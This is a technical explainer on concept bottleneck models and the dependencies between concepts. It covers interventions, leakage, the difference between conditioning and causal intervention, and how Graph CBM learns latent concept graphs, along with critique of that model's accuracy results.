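# Dependencies between concepts in concept bottleneck models: latent concept graphs and their effect on intervention

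## Concept bottleneck models and the assumption that concepts are independent

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first predicts a fixed list of human-readable properties of its input, called concepts, and then predicts a target from those concepts alone. Given a photograph of a bird, for example, it estimates whether the bird has a yellow crown, black wings or a hooked beak, and then predicts the species from those estimates. A person can inspect the predicted concepts to see what an answer is based on, correct any that are wrong, and have the model compute its answer again.

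Most concept bottleneck models predict each concept separately. Correcting the predicted crown color therefore doesn't change the predictions for the throat or belly, even though a bird with a yellow crown is quite likely to be yellow elsewhere. Since 2022, researchers have proposed a series of models that represent such relations. How useful this added structure is depends a good deal on the details of the basic model, especially what happens when someone corrects a concept.

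### The two stages

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its present name and form. Simpler versions had existed for recognising faces and animals since about 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. The model is a composition $f(g(x))$, in which a concept predictor $g$ maps the input $x$ to a vector $\hat c$ of $k$ predicted concept values, and a target predictor $f$ maps $\hat c$ to a predicted target $\hat y$. Koh and colleagues take a standard network, resize one of its layers to $k$ neurons, and add a loss term that trains each neuron to match one annotated concept. The training data must include concept annotations, but new inputs don't need them.

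There are three ways to train the pair. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict concepts from images while $f$ learns to predict targets from the true, annotated concepts, and the two meet only at test time. Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ on the concepts that $g$ predicts. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

$$L_Y(f(g(x)),\,y) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}(g(x),\,c),$$

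where $L_Y$ measures the error on the target, $L_{C_j}$ the error on concept $j$, and $\lambda$ how much the concepts count. As $\lambda$ goes to zero the model turns into an ordinary network with no particular meaning in its middle layer.

The bottleneck reduces accuracy less than one might expect. On a bird-identification task, the species error was 24.0% with independent training, 24.3% with sequential training and 19.9% with joint training, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. On a second task, grading the severity of arthritis from knee x-rays using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the standard one. Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared against one kind of scene in training and a different kind in testing. The standard network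 then misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. Several species share each concept, so a concept correlates less with any one background than a species does. As they point out, the advantage depends on the choice of concepts and the kind of shift, so an arbitrary list of concepts may not provide it.

### Correcting a concept

Intervention means setting one or more concept values by hand at test time and recomputing the target. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) write the resulting output as $f(\hat c_{\setminus S}, c_S)$, where $S$ is the set of concepts that a person corrects. The model replaces its predictions for $S$ with the true values $c_S$ and keeps its own predictions $\hat c_{\setminus S}$ for the other concepts.

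In experiments, a program that looks up the annotated value nearly always replaces the person who corrects the concepts. Using such a program in place of a radiologist, Koh and colleagues found that correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the typical grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

In the bird task, the sequential and joint versions of $f$ take raw scores (logits) as input, which a sigmoid function $\sigma$ would turn into probabilities. A true value of 1 corresponds to an infinite score, so it cannot be copied in directly. Koh and colleagues instead set the score to the 95th percentile of its values over the training data if the concept is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. They suspected that this rule was part of the reason corrections helped those models less than the independently trained one. A joint model that fed probabilities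 to $f$ responded better to corrections, but its error before any correction was 22.4%, up from 19.9% with logits.

Good accuracy does not guarantee that correcting a model's concepts will improve its predictions. On the x-rays, a joint model with a very small $\lambda$ got slightly worse when its predicted concepts were replaced with the true ones, because its middle layer no longer matched them. The independent model did a little worse than the others before any correction and best once all ten concepts were correct, as expected, since its target predictor was trained only on true concepts.

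What the target predictor receives matters in another way too. A soft bottleneck passes on probabilities or scores, while a hard bottleneck passes on only zeros and ones. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, writes the prediction of a hard model as an average over all possible concept vectors:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c' \in \{0,1\}^k} p(y \mid c')\, p(c' \mid x).$$

With 112 concepts there are $2^{112}$ terms, so in practice people either draw a few random vectors and average the results, or round each probability to 0 or 1. Hard models discard the model's degree of confidence and tend to be somewhat less accurate as a result. In Park's runs, accuracy fell only slightly, from 67.5% to 67.3% on birds and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

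The reason to accept that loss is leakage, which is information about the target that the concept values carry beyond what the concepts mean. A network can learn to encode something else about the species in the difference between scores of 0.79 and 0.83 for "black wings", even though a reader learns nothing useful about the wings from that difference. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which requires each component to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from carrying other information. The component's label is then misleading, and overwriting the component changes more than the concept. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), leakage can arise in both joint and sequential training when the target predictor is trained on soft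 values. The first remedy described in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) is to train the two stages separately on hard concepts, which reduces accuracy.

A concept embedding model (CEM) goes the other way and widens the channel. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, had in mind tasks where the list of concepts is too short to determine the target, such as one with six facial attributes and 256 classes. Their model computes two vectors from the image for every concept $i$, $u_i$ for "present" and $w_i$ for "absent", and mixes them into a single vector $v_i$ by the predicted probability $\hat p_i$:

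$$v_i = \hat p_i\, u_i + (1-\hat p_i)\, w_i.$$

The target predictor takes the concatenated mixed vectors as input. Suppose the model gives a concept probability 0.1 and an expert says it is present. The correction sets $\hat p_i$ to 1, which replaces the mixture of one tenth "present" and nine tenths "absent" with the "present" vector alone. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues make such corrections at random during training so that the target predictor learns to handle them. The vectors carry far more information than a binary value, which helps accuracy but leaves more room for leakage. The probabilities $\hat p_i$ remain separate from one another, so a CEM, like a plain CBM, does not account for dependencies between concepts.

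### Where the concepts come from

The models described so far are concept-supervised, which means people have annotated their training images with concepts. This annotation is expensive, and two widely used alternatives avoid most of it.

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) builds a CBM from a pretrained network. It represents each concept as a direction in the network's internal vector space. One way to find this direction is to collect images with and without the concept (50 pairs in the paper), fit a linear classifier to separate them, and take the vector perpendicular to the boundary. These images can come from a different dataset. Another way is to encode the concept's name with CLIP, a pretrained model that places images and texts in one shared vector space. The score of concept $i$ is the projection of the image's vector onto the direction $c_i$,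 given by $\langle f(x), c_i\rangle / \lVert c_i\rVert^2$, where $f(x)$ here is the pretrained network's output. A sparse linear layer predicts the target from these scores.

On CIFAR-100 this reached 52.0% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the original network. Adding a second predictor that reads the original vector directly raised accuracy to 68.0%. However, a person can then no longer cleanly change one concept, because the second predictor may still use information about that concept from the original vector. Koh and colleagues had warned of this problem with side channels in general.

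The label-free CBM needs no human annotators, even to choose the list of concepts. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 for the features most important for recognising each class. They dropped phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too close in meaning to a class name, and near-duplicates. They then trained a layer on top of a frozen network so that each neuron's activity over the training images tracks CLIP's score for one concept, discarded the neurons that tracked badly, and fitted a sparse final layer with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. On birds, the label-free CBM reached 74.3% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for the standard network. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, it reached 72.0%, compared with 76.1%.

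Concepts can still be related after near-duplicates are removed. "Whiskers" and "tail" are not synonyms, but they appear on the same animals. Corrections also mean less in a label-free model. An intervention has to replace one continuous activation with another, and as Park notes, the supervision behind these activations is only as reliable as CLIP is at identifying what an individual image contains.

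### Measuring the effect of corrections

Most of the evidence comes from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The version that Koh and colleagues prepared has 112 binary concepts that describe features such as wing colour and beak shape. They set the concept labels by majority vote within each species, so all birds of a species have the same labels. This simplification affects any model that learns relations between concepts.

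Intervention curves are the usual way to report the effect of corrections. They plot target accuracy against the number of concepts revealed. The normalised area under the curve (AUC) is the curve's average height and summarises it in one number. A high AUC means that accuracy rises early.

The curve depends on the order in which concepts are corrected. A random policy picks concepts by chance, while an uncertainty policy picks the concept whose predicted probability $\hat c_i$ is closest to 0.5, which Shin and colleagues express as the largest $1/\lvert \hat c_i - 0.5\rvert$. On CUB, they needed 43 corrections to halve the error of a standard CBM with the random policy and 12 with the uncertainty policy.

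Whether concepts are corrected singly or in groups also matters, and results for the two are not comparable. Many of CUB's concepts are alternatives, such as "wing is red" and "wing is black", and a person who reports the wing colour settles all of them at once. Koh and colleagues therefore corrected concepts in groups. When Shin and colleagues did the same, halving the error took 11 of the 28 groups when groups were chosen at random and 7 when they were chosen by uncertainty, so most of the gap between the policies had closed. Grouping in effect specifies some of the dependence between concepts by hand.

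Comparing models under the uncertainty policy is also complicated because each model's own probabilities determine which concepts a person checks. More reliable probabilities lead to a better selection of concepts, so a model's curve can rise faster even if correcting one concept doesn't change its predictions for the others. A random policy gives a cleaner test of whether corrections spread, though nobody would choose to work that way in practice.

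### The independence assumption

In a standard CBM the probability of a whole vector of concepts, given the input, is a product with one factor per concept:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} p(c_j \mid x), \qquad p(c_j = 1 \mid x) = \sigma(\mu_j(x)),$$

where $\mu_j(x)$ is the score that the network computes for concept $j$. The consequence for corrections takes one line. Write $c_S$ for the corrected concepts and $c_{\text{rest}}$ for the others. Then

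$$p(c_{\text{rest}} \mid x, c_S) = \frac{p(c_S \mid x)\; p(c_{\text{rest}} \mid x)}{p(c_S \mid x)} = p(c_{\text{rest}} \mid x).$$

A standard CBM assumes that concepts are independent given the input, so correcting any number of them does not change its predictions for the rest. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a yellow warbler, a bird that is yellow all over. When a user tells the model that the primary colour is yellow, the probability of a yellow crown should rise, making the answer "yellow warbler" more likely. In a standard CBM, the probability of a yellow crown stays the same.

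The model assumes that concepts are independent for a fixed input, so the assumption concerns only the uncertainty that remains after the model has processed the photograph. Yellow crowns and yellow bellies can still be related across birds in general. A CBM can predict both for one photograph and neither for the next, and its predictions can be strongly correlated over a whole dataset.

A blurred picture might leave two bird species equally likely, one with a yellow crown and a yellow belly, the other with neither. The correct probability is then 0.5 for each concept, and a CBM can get both right. But the product rule gives a probability of 0.25 to a bird with a yellow crown and no yellow on its belly, which matches neither species. If someone confirms the yellow crown, the probability of a yellow belly should rise to 1, but the model leaves it at 0.5. When the picture is sharp and every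 probability is close to 0 or 1, the product rule does almost no harm. The independence assumption therefore does the most harm on the inputs where a person has reason to intervene.

*Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) states the assumption differently, describing existing models as treating concepts as independent "given the label", meaning the target. This is not the same as independence given the input, and on CUB the first holds while the second fails. All birds of a species have the same concept labels in CUB, so the labels are constant once the species is known, and constants are trivially independent. Given only a photograph, the same labels depend heavily on one another, because each is a clue to the species. Independence given the input is the sense that matters in what follows, because it blocks a correction to one concept from spreading to others.

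### Learning a fact and forcing a fact

Calling a correction an "intervention" can be confusing, because the word also has a stricter meaning in the study of cause and effect. The following example shows the difference.

Suppose that, given a patient's input $x$, the probability that the patient smokes is 0.3. Smoking causes coughs, so the probability of a cough is 0.8 if the patient smokes and 0.2 if not. The overall probability of a cough is therefore $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.38$.

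Now a doctor reports that the patient does have a cough. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{smoker} \mid \text{cough}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.38} \approx 0.63.$$

This is conditioning. The cough is evidence of smoking and more than doubles its probability. Suppose instead that someone makes the patient cough, for instance with pepper. The cough is then no longer evidence of smoking, whose probability stays at 0.3. This is called a do-intervention, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation $do(\cdot)$. On a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, it cuts the arrows into the forced variable and leaves the probabilities of its causes unchanged, whereas conditioning updates them. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) restates this distinction from Pearl.

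An independent model answers 0.3 in either case. For the forced cough this happens to be right. The coincidence disappears in the other direction, since forcing a cause does change its effects:

| Change to the patient's concepts | Conditioning | Do-intervention | Independent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough set to "present": probability of smoking | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Smoking set to "yes": probability of a cough | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

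Correcting a mispredicted concept calls for conditioning on its true value. A doctor who changes "no cough" to "cough" corrects the model's information about the patient without changing the patient, so the probability of everything associated with a cough should change too. Almudévar and colleagues therefore write the desired result of a correction as a conditional probability, $p(\hat y \mid c_j = \alpha, x)$. In their formula for how a CBM computes this probability, the other components keep their old distribution given $x$, which again assumes independence.

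(Strictly, the choice of what to report can be evidence too. A doctor who speaks up only about errors says something about the other concepts by keeping silent. The random and uncertainty policies avoid this complication, since they choose concepts without looking at the true values.)

Sometimes changing one concept should leave the others unchanged. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe a user who takes a black bird with a black beak, changes its size from medium to large while holding every other concept constant, and finds that the prediction changes from crow to raven. The user is testing how the target predictor works, not reporting a fact about the bird, so a model that also revised the beak would invalidate the test. A model with dependent concepts should let users either change one concept alone or update related concepts too, and should make clear which they are doing.

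### Every concept as a direct cause

A standard CBM can also mislead in the step from concepts to target. Every concept feeds directly into the target predictor, and none feeds into another concept. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this a bipartite structure and object that it presents all concepts as direct causes of the target. Their example is a model that attributes a diagnosis of lung cancer to the concepts "smoker" and "cough". Someone who reads this explanation might conclude that less coughing would mean less risk of cancer. Switching "cough" off does lower the model's predicted risk, but treating a patient's cough with syrup does not lower their actual risk.

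Koh and colleagues state that they study changes to a predicted concept within the model, not changes to the concept in reality. They give the example of a swollen knee. Swelling accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. It is still a good concept for predicting arthritis, and correcting a wrong value for it can improve the prediction. That is enough for a user who only wants better predictions, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the same model to decide what to do.

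Fixing one of these faults does not fix the other. A model could capture perfectly how smoking and coughing go together, raise the probability of smoking to 0.63 once coughing is observed, and still feed both concepts into the diagnosis as if each were a cause. De Felice and colleagues criticize the stochastic CBMs of Vandenhirtz and colleagues for this, because those models relax the independence assumption but record only associations. Most models that add relations between concepts do the same, and association is the right thing for them to capture, because correcting a concept calls for conditioning on its corrected value.

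## How Graph CBM learns a latent concept graph

The graph concept bottleneck model (Graph CBM) of Xu and colleagues adds a graph to an existing CBM. Each node is a concept, and each edge has a weight that determines how strongly two concepts' scores affect each other. The model learns these weights during training, without any specification of which concepts belong together, and Xu and colleagues call the learned graph a latent concept graph. They assume that a single graph holds for a whole dataset, because "fur" and "whiskers" suggest "tail" in any picture. They also assume that each image activates only some of the nodes.

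The model first scores the concepts, much as a CBM without a graph does. It then mixes each score with the scores of connected concepts and predicts the target from the mixed scores.

### Scoring the concepts

An encoder is a network that turns an image or a phrase into a vector. In the label-free version of Graph CBM, a pretrained encoder such as CLIP turns the image into a vector $z$ of length $d$ and the name of concept $j$ into a vector $t_j$ of the same length. The initial score of the concept is their dot product,

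$$\hat c_j = \langle t_j, z \rangle,$$

which is larger the better the phrase fits the image. This score is not a probability and can be negative. Xu and colleagues count a concept as active in an image if its score is positive. When the dataset has concept annotations, a small trainable network computes the scores from $z$ instead, and the text encoder is unnecessary.

Graph CBM does not update its pretrained encoders during training. Xu and colleagues consider this necessary because training everything together would turn the model into an ordinary end-to-end network, and the concept scores might lose their meaning.

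A $k \times k$ adjacency matrix $A$ can store the graph of $k$ concepts. Its entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between concepts $i$ and $j$. Graph CBM has three such matrices, one for each layer. Their entries start out random. Xu and colleagues also tried starting from the similarity between concept vectors, but it made little difference.

All images share the same three matrices, but the concept scores differ from image to image, so an edge from "whiskers" has little effect on an image where "whiskers" scores close to zero. The matrices are fairly small. The label-free experiments on CUB use 370 concepts, which gives about 411,000 weights across the three layers. A chest x-ray dataset with 11 concepts needs only 363.

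### Mixing the scores

In message passing, a network recomputes each node's value from the node's own value and those of its neighbours. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the version that Graph CBM uses. Among other tasks, they used it to sort scientific papers by topic when only 20 papers per topic had labels. Papers tend to cite others on the same topic, so each paper's neighbours in the citation network helped to classify it. The citations were known in advance, and training fitted weights that transformed each paper's features. Graph CBM has no such weights and must learn the graph itself during training.

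Each layer first adds 1 to every diagonal entry of its adjacency matrix, so that a concept keeps part of its own score, and then rescales the entries:

$$\tilde A = A + I, \qquad D_i = \sum_j \tilde A_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{\tilde A_{ij}}{\sqrt{D_i D_j}}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $D_i$ is the total weight of concept $i$'s connections, including its connection to itself. Kipf and Welling chose this scaling because values could become very large or vanish when a deep network applied a simpler version many times.

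Let $a^{(l)}$ be the vector of concept scores after layer $l$, starting from $a^{(0)} = \hat c$. Let $E^{(l)}$ be a table with one vector per concept, starting from the encoded names $t_j$. Each layer updates both with the same matrix:

$$a^{(l)} = \rho\big(P^{(l)} a^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad E^{(l)} = \rho\big(P^{(l)} [\,a^{(l-1)} \odot E^{(l-1)}\,]\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the model multiplies each concept's vector by that concept's score before mixing, so weakly active concepts contribute little. The fixed nonlinear function $\rho$ acts on each entry separately. After the third layer, the model passes the mixed scores $\tilde c = a^{(3)}$ to the target predictor, a small neural network.

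The concept vectors $E$ do not appear in the score update, so they do not directly affect the prediction. They matter only during training, when they help determine the weights of the shared matrices.

### A three-concept example

The numbers in this example follow from the formula, not from a trained model, and they cover a single layer without the nonlinear function. Let concept 1 be "yellow crown", concept 2 "yellow belly" and concept 3 "hooked beak". An edge of weight 1 joins the first two, and the third is isolated. Then

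$$\tilde A = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0\\ 1&1&0\\ 0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = (2,\,2,\,1), \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5&0.5&0\\ 0.5&0.5&0\\ 0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose a bird has all three features but the model misses the crown, so the initial scores are $(0, 1, 1)$. The layer turns them into $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$. The mistake about the crown lowers the belly score, which was correct. If a person then sets the crown to 1, the initial scores become $(1, 1, 1)$ and the layer leaves them unchanged. The correction raises both the crown and belly scores, whereas in a plain CBM it would raise only the crown score.

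The correction works less well if the model misses both yellow parts and starts from $(0,0,1)$. Setting the crown to 1 gives $(1,0,1)$, which the layer turns into $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$. The belly's score has moved in the right direction, but the crown's has fallen to 0.5, even though the person has just corrected it. This happens because the update averages the corrected value with the neighbour's score instead of holding it fixed.

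The scores $(0,1,1)$ and $(1,0,1)$ both produce the output $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$, so a target predictor that receives only this output can't distinguish a bird with just a yellow crown from one with just a yellow belly. A weaker edge keeps the two cases distinct. With a weight of 0.25, $(1,0,1)$ becomes $(0.8, 0.2, 1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ becomes $(0.2, 0.8, 1)$.

Writing the correction back in after every layer would hold it fixed. With the original weight of 1, the scores after three layers would then be $(1, 0.875, 1)$, which is close to what the person would expect. Graph CBM's update doesn't do this. Corrections may still work, because the target predictor learns from mixed scores and can learn to treat 0.5 as strong evidence. But the update doesn't guarantee that a concept someone has confirmed has a probability of 1, as it should.

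### Training the graph

Xu and colleagues want the graph to capture relations among the concepts themselves, and they worry that target labels would introduce spurious links. They therefore add two contrastive losses that don't use labels. These losses train the network to make an image's representation similar to that of its own activated concept graph and different from those of the graphs for other images in the same training batch.

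For the first of these losses, the model averages the $k$ concept vectors after the last layer into one vector $g_i$ that represents the graph of image $i$. It then computes

$$r_i = \frac{e^{\,s(z_i,\, g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j \neq i} e^{\,s(z_i,\, g_j)/\tau}}, \qquad L_{\text{emb}} = -\log \sum_i r_i,$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors and $\tau = 0.3$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. An increase of 0.3 in the similarity between an image and its own graph multiplies the numerator by about 2.7. The loss falls when images resemble their own graphs more than they resemble the others. With frozen encoders and dot-product scores, the adjacency matrices are the only thing that training can adjust to bring this about.

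The second loss, $L_{\text{act}}$, has the same form but compares scores instead of vectors. A small network maps the image vector $z_i$ to $k$ numbers, and the loss is lower when these numbers are similar to the mixed concept scores $\tilde c_i$. Training therefore favors mixed scores that can be matched to the image they came from.

In the label-free setting the full loss is

$$L = L_Y + \alpha\,(L_{\text{emb}} + L_{\text{act}}) + \beta\, \lVert A \rVert_1,$$

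where $L_Y$ is the error on the target and $\lVert A \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all edge weights. This last term is a sparsity penalty. It pushes weights towards zero, and a larger $\beta$ leaves fewer edges. The experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and use values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.2, depending on the dataset and base model.

Both the target labels and the contrastive terms influence the graph. The target predictor takes the mixed scores as input, and these scores depend on the adjacency matrices, so reducing $L_Y$ also changes the edges. Two concepts may therefore be connected because mixing them makes the classes easier to separate, whether or not they tend to occur together.

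With concept annotations, the loss changes to

$$L = L_Y + L_C(\tilde c,\, c) + \alpha\, L_{\text{act}} + \beta\, \lVert A \rVert_1,$$

where $L_C$ measures how far the mixed scores $\tilde c$ are from the annotated concepts $c$. The loss on concept vectors drops out. The values of $\alpha$ are smaller, from 0.01 to 0.07, and $\beta$ is zero in every concept-supervised experiment.

The concept loss applies to the scores after mixing, but a person's correction changes the scores before mixing. The loss doesn't directly require the initial score for "yellow crown" to be near 1 when the crown is yellow, as long as the three layers produce a final score near 1, so 1 may not be the right value to use for a correction. Koh and colleagues had a similar problem with logits and solved it by using typical values from the training data.

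### What an edge means

An edge weight in Graph CBM is a learned mixing weight that determines how much of one concept's score the model adds to another's. The formula doesn't support interpreting a weight of 0.5 between "yellow crown" and "yellow belly" as the probability of one given the other. The coefficients used to mix the scores need not add up to 1. For example, if concept 1 has edges of weight 1 to both concept 2 and concept 3, and all three scores start at 1, a single layer without the nonlinear function gives concept 1 a score of about 1.15 and the other two about 0.91.

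Mixing also differs from conditioning in how it responds to the image. With the earlier edge of weight 0.25, raising the crown's score from 0 to 1 adds 0.2 to the belly's score, whether the belly is hidden by a branch or clearly visible and white. Conditioning would change the belly's probability a lot if the belly were hidden, but hardly at all if it were clearly visible. In Graph CBM, the nonlinear function can make the size of the change vary somewhat, but the edge weight is the same for every image.

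The graph affects the concept predictions even when nobody has corrected a concept, as the missed crown in the example showed. Exact conditioning, by contrast, leaves every probability unchanged until someone reveals a concept's value. It then keeps that value fixed and updates the other concepts given both the image and the revealed value. The latent class model that Park proposes works this way.

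Concepts that exclude each other are also a problem. A bird whose wings are entirely red does not have black wings, so confirming red should lower the score for black, but an edge with a positive weight raises it. A negative weight could lower it, but the scaling step divides by the square root of the total weight at each concept, which fails if negative weights bring the total to zero or below. The target predictor can partly compensate by learning that a high score for red matters more than a moderate score for black.

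Xu and colleagues combine the three matrices into one picture by including every edge that appears in at least one layer. This leaves out the order in which the layers act. Suppose that "belly" and "beak" are connected only in the first layer, and "crown" and "belly" only in the third. A change to the beak can then reach the belly in layer 1 and the crown in layer 3. But a change to the crown reaches the belly only in layer 3, the last layer, so it can't go on to reach the beak. The picture shows a chain of three concepts, but it doesn't show that influence flows along the chain in only one direction. Conditioning couldn't produce this one-way influence, because if the beak is evidence about the crown, the crown is also evidence about the beak.

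The edges also do not represent causes. If a trained graph connected "smoker" and "cough" in all three layers, raising either score would raise the other. Raising the "smoker" score makes sense when a patient reports a cough, because coughing is evidence of smoking, but forcing someone to cough would not make them a smoker.

In the label-free graph that Xu and colleagues report for CUB, one edge joins "a loud, harsh cry" to "a raucous call". The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, and neither describes anything visible in a photograph. The edge seems to join two versions of one concept that both remained after the concept list was filtered, although Xu and colleagues present it as a less obvious connection than the similarities of colour or body part that a language model tends to list.

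For chest x-rays in the CheXpert dataset, Xu and colleagues asked ChatGPT why some findings connected in the graph might be related. It suggested, for example, that heart failure can both enlarge the central part of the chest and lead to fluid around the lungs. This explanation is medically sensible, but a language model could probably produce one like it for most pairs of chest findings, so it is weak evidence that the connection reflects a real relation. The explanation also involves a common cause, which an edge between the two findings does not represent.

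They also observe that concepts belonging to the same class tend to be connected. This is hard to interpret in the x-ray task, because Xu and colleagues created the three classes by sorting the 11 findings into heart, lung and pleural groups (the pleura is the lining around the lungs). Connecting findings from the same group helps predict such a class even if those findings rarely occur in the same patient.

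### Adding the graph to existing models

Xu and colleagues describe the graph as a "plug-and-play module". It takes in and returns $k$ scores, so it fits between the concept predictor and the target predictor of many existing models. They add it to the four models below in their main experiments, and to a fifth, the concept discovery model (CDM), in a smaller case study. CDM limits how many concepts the target prediction uses.

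| Base model | Source of concept information | Sparsity penalty in the graph version |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | Language model and CLIP | Yes |
| Post-hoc CBM | Language model and CLIP | Yes |
| Standard CBM | Human annotations | No |
| Concept embedding model | Human annotations | No |

The fit is least direct for the concept embedding model, whose target predictor normally takes a vector for each concept instead of a single score. For the annotated x-rays, the image encoder is BioViL, a network pretrained on x-ray data, rather than CLIP.

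The module trains quickly. On one graphics processor, the graph versions of the standard CBM and the concept embedding model took about 8 to 12 minutes to train on CUB and the x-rays. The slowest was the label-free graph model on CIFAR-100, which took two and a half hours with 892 concepts. The number of weights grows with the square of the number of concepts, so very long concept lists would take more compute.

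Adding the graph also makes predictions harder to interpret. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 works on concept bottlenecks in *What's in the Bottle?* and found that a linear layer is by far the most common target predictor. Its weights show directly how much each concept counts towards each class, and in the label-free and post-hoc CBMs most of these weights are zero. In Graph CBM, the score labelled "yellow crown" already contains parts of other concepts' scores when it reaches the target predictor, which is itself a small neural network. The graph shows readers how concepts are connected, but they can no longer trace an answer back to a short list of weighted concepts.

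### Sparse and dense graphs

Xu and colleagues obtain sparse graphs in the label-free setting and dense graphs when the concepts have annotations. They argue that language models produce many redundant concepts, which a dense graph would blend together, while annotated lists are shorter and more informative. They add that annotations show which concepts occur together, and the graph can learn those relations.

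Both reasons are plausible, but the training settings alone may explain much of the difference. The label-free models are trained with a penalty on every nonzero edge weight, while the concept-supervised models, with $\beta$ set to zero, have no such penalty. Without it, training is unlikely to bring a useless weight all the way to zero. A fair comparison would vary $\beta$ in both settings. Xu and colleagues do vary it for the post-hoc CBM on CUB, where sparser graphs give better accuracy.

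The contrastive losses also affect graph density. When Xu and colleagues trained label-free models with only the loss on concept vectors, the sparsity penalty had little effect and the graphs became too dense. With only the loss on scores, the graphs became too sparse. Using both losses let $\beta$ control the number of edges.

They attribute the poor results of dense label-free graphs to over-smoothing, in which repeated message passing makes the values of different nodes increasingly similar. In the three-concept example, with an edge of weight 0.25, the scores of the first two concepts start at $(1, 0)$ and become $(0.8, 0.2)$ after one layer, $(0.68, 0.32)$ after two and about $(0.61, 0.39)$ after three. Each layer reduces the difference between them by 40%. Some mixing can still be useful. *Position* (2026) describes an experiment on a karate club's social network in which repeated updates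 first made the groups easier to separate and then made all the members look the same.

Sparse graphs limit this blurring because they tend to split into disconnected pieces. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) derives the effect of repeated updates with this kind of scaled matrix in the linear case. Within each connected piece, the values settle into a single pattern that depends only on how strongly connected each node is. Values in different pieces never mix, and an isolated concept keeps its score, as the hooked beak does in the example. Three layers are too few for complete collapse if the edges are weak, but they can blur the scores considerably in a graph where every concept has dozens of neighbours.

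To make the dense graphs easier to read, Xu and colleagues pruned them. They removed one edge at a time, checked the model's performance, and deleted the edge for good if performance stayed the same or improved. On CUB this reduced the graph from 679 edges to 239, while species accuracy rose slightly, from 80.03% to 80.40%. (The concept score they list beside these figures, 83.20%, matches their x-ray model and not their bird model, which scored 68.33%. The edge counts must belong to the birds, since 11 x-ray findings form only 55 pairs.)

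"Dense" is relative here. The 112 bird concepts form 6,216 pairs. If each edge joins one pair, the original graph connects about one pair in nine and the pruned graph about one in 26.

Nearly two thirds of the edges could be removed without any loss of performance, so an edge in the original graph is poor evidence that two concepts are related. The remaining edges are somewhat more informative, but the procedure kept them because they helped the model perform, whether or not the relation was real. If two edges carry much the same information, the procedure may delete whichever it tries first and keep the other, so trying the edges in a different order could leave a different graph with about the same accuracy.

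## Whether the latent graph improves accuracy, intervention and robustness

In their accuracy tables, Xu and colleagues compare models with and without the graph 18 times, and the graph version predicts the target more accurately in every comparison. The average gain is 1.3 percentage points, or 0.8 without one very large gain. The graph models also respond better to interventions. It is harder to tell whether relations between concepts produce these improvements, because the graph models differ from their baselines in other ways too, and one of the two intervention tests doesn't correct individual concepts at all.

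### Accuracy without concept annotations

The largest gains come from models that take their concepts from a language model and CLIP. The table gives target accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs (four for ImageNet and Places365). Flower102 has photographs of 102 kinds of flower, HAM10000 has close-ups of skin lesions, and Places365 has images of scenes.

| Dataset | Label-free CBM | With graph | Post-hoc CBM | With graph |
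|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 73.90 | 75.59 | 74.69 | 77.95 |
| Flower102 | 84.77 | 86.00 | 79.01 | 89.25 |
| HAM10000 | 66.76 | 67.47 | 77.61 | 78.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.40 | 86.54 | 95.71 | 95.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.16 | 65.96 | 80.02 | 80.86 |
| ImageNet | – | – | 77.49 | 78.48 |
| Places365 | – | – | 55.16 | 55.25 |

Most of these gains are small but larger than chance variation between runs would explain. The exception is Places365, where the gain of 0.09 points is no bigger than the typical difference between two runs of the same model.

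The ten-point gain on flowers probably has more to do with the baseline than with the graph. The post-hoc CBM is 0.8 to 14.9 points more accurate than the label-free CBM on the other four datasets the two base models share, but almost six points less accurate on flowers. Adding the graph puts it ahead again, so something seems to have lowered the post-hoc CBM's accuracy on this dataset in particular.

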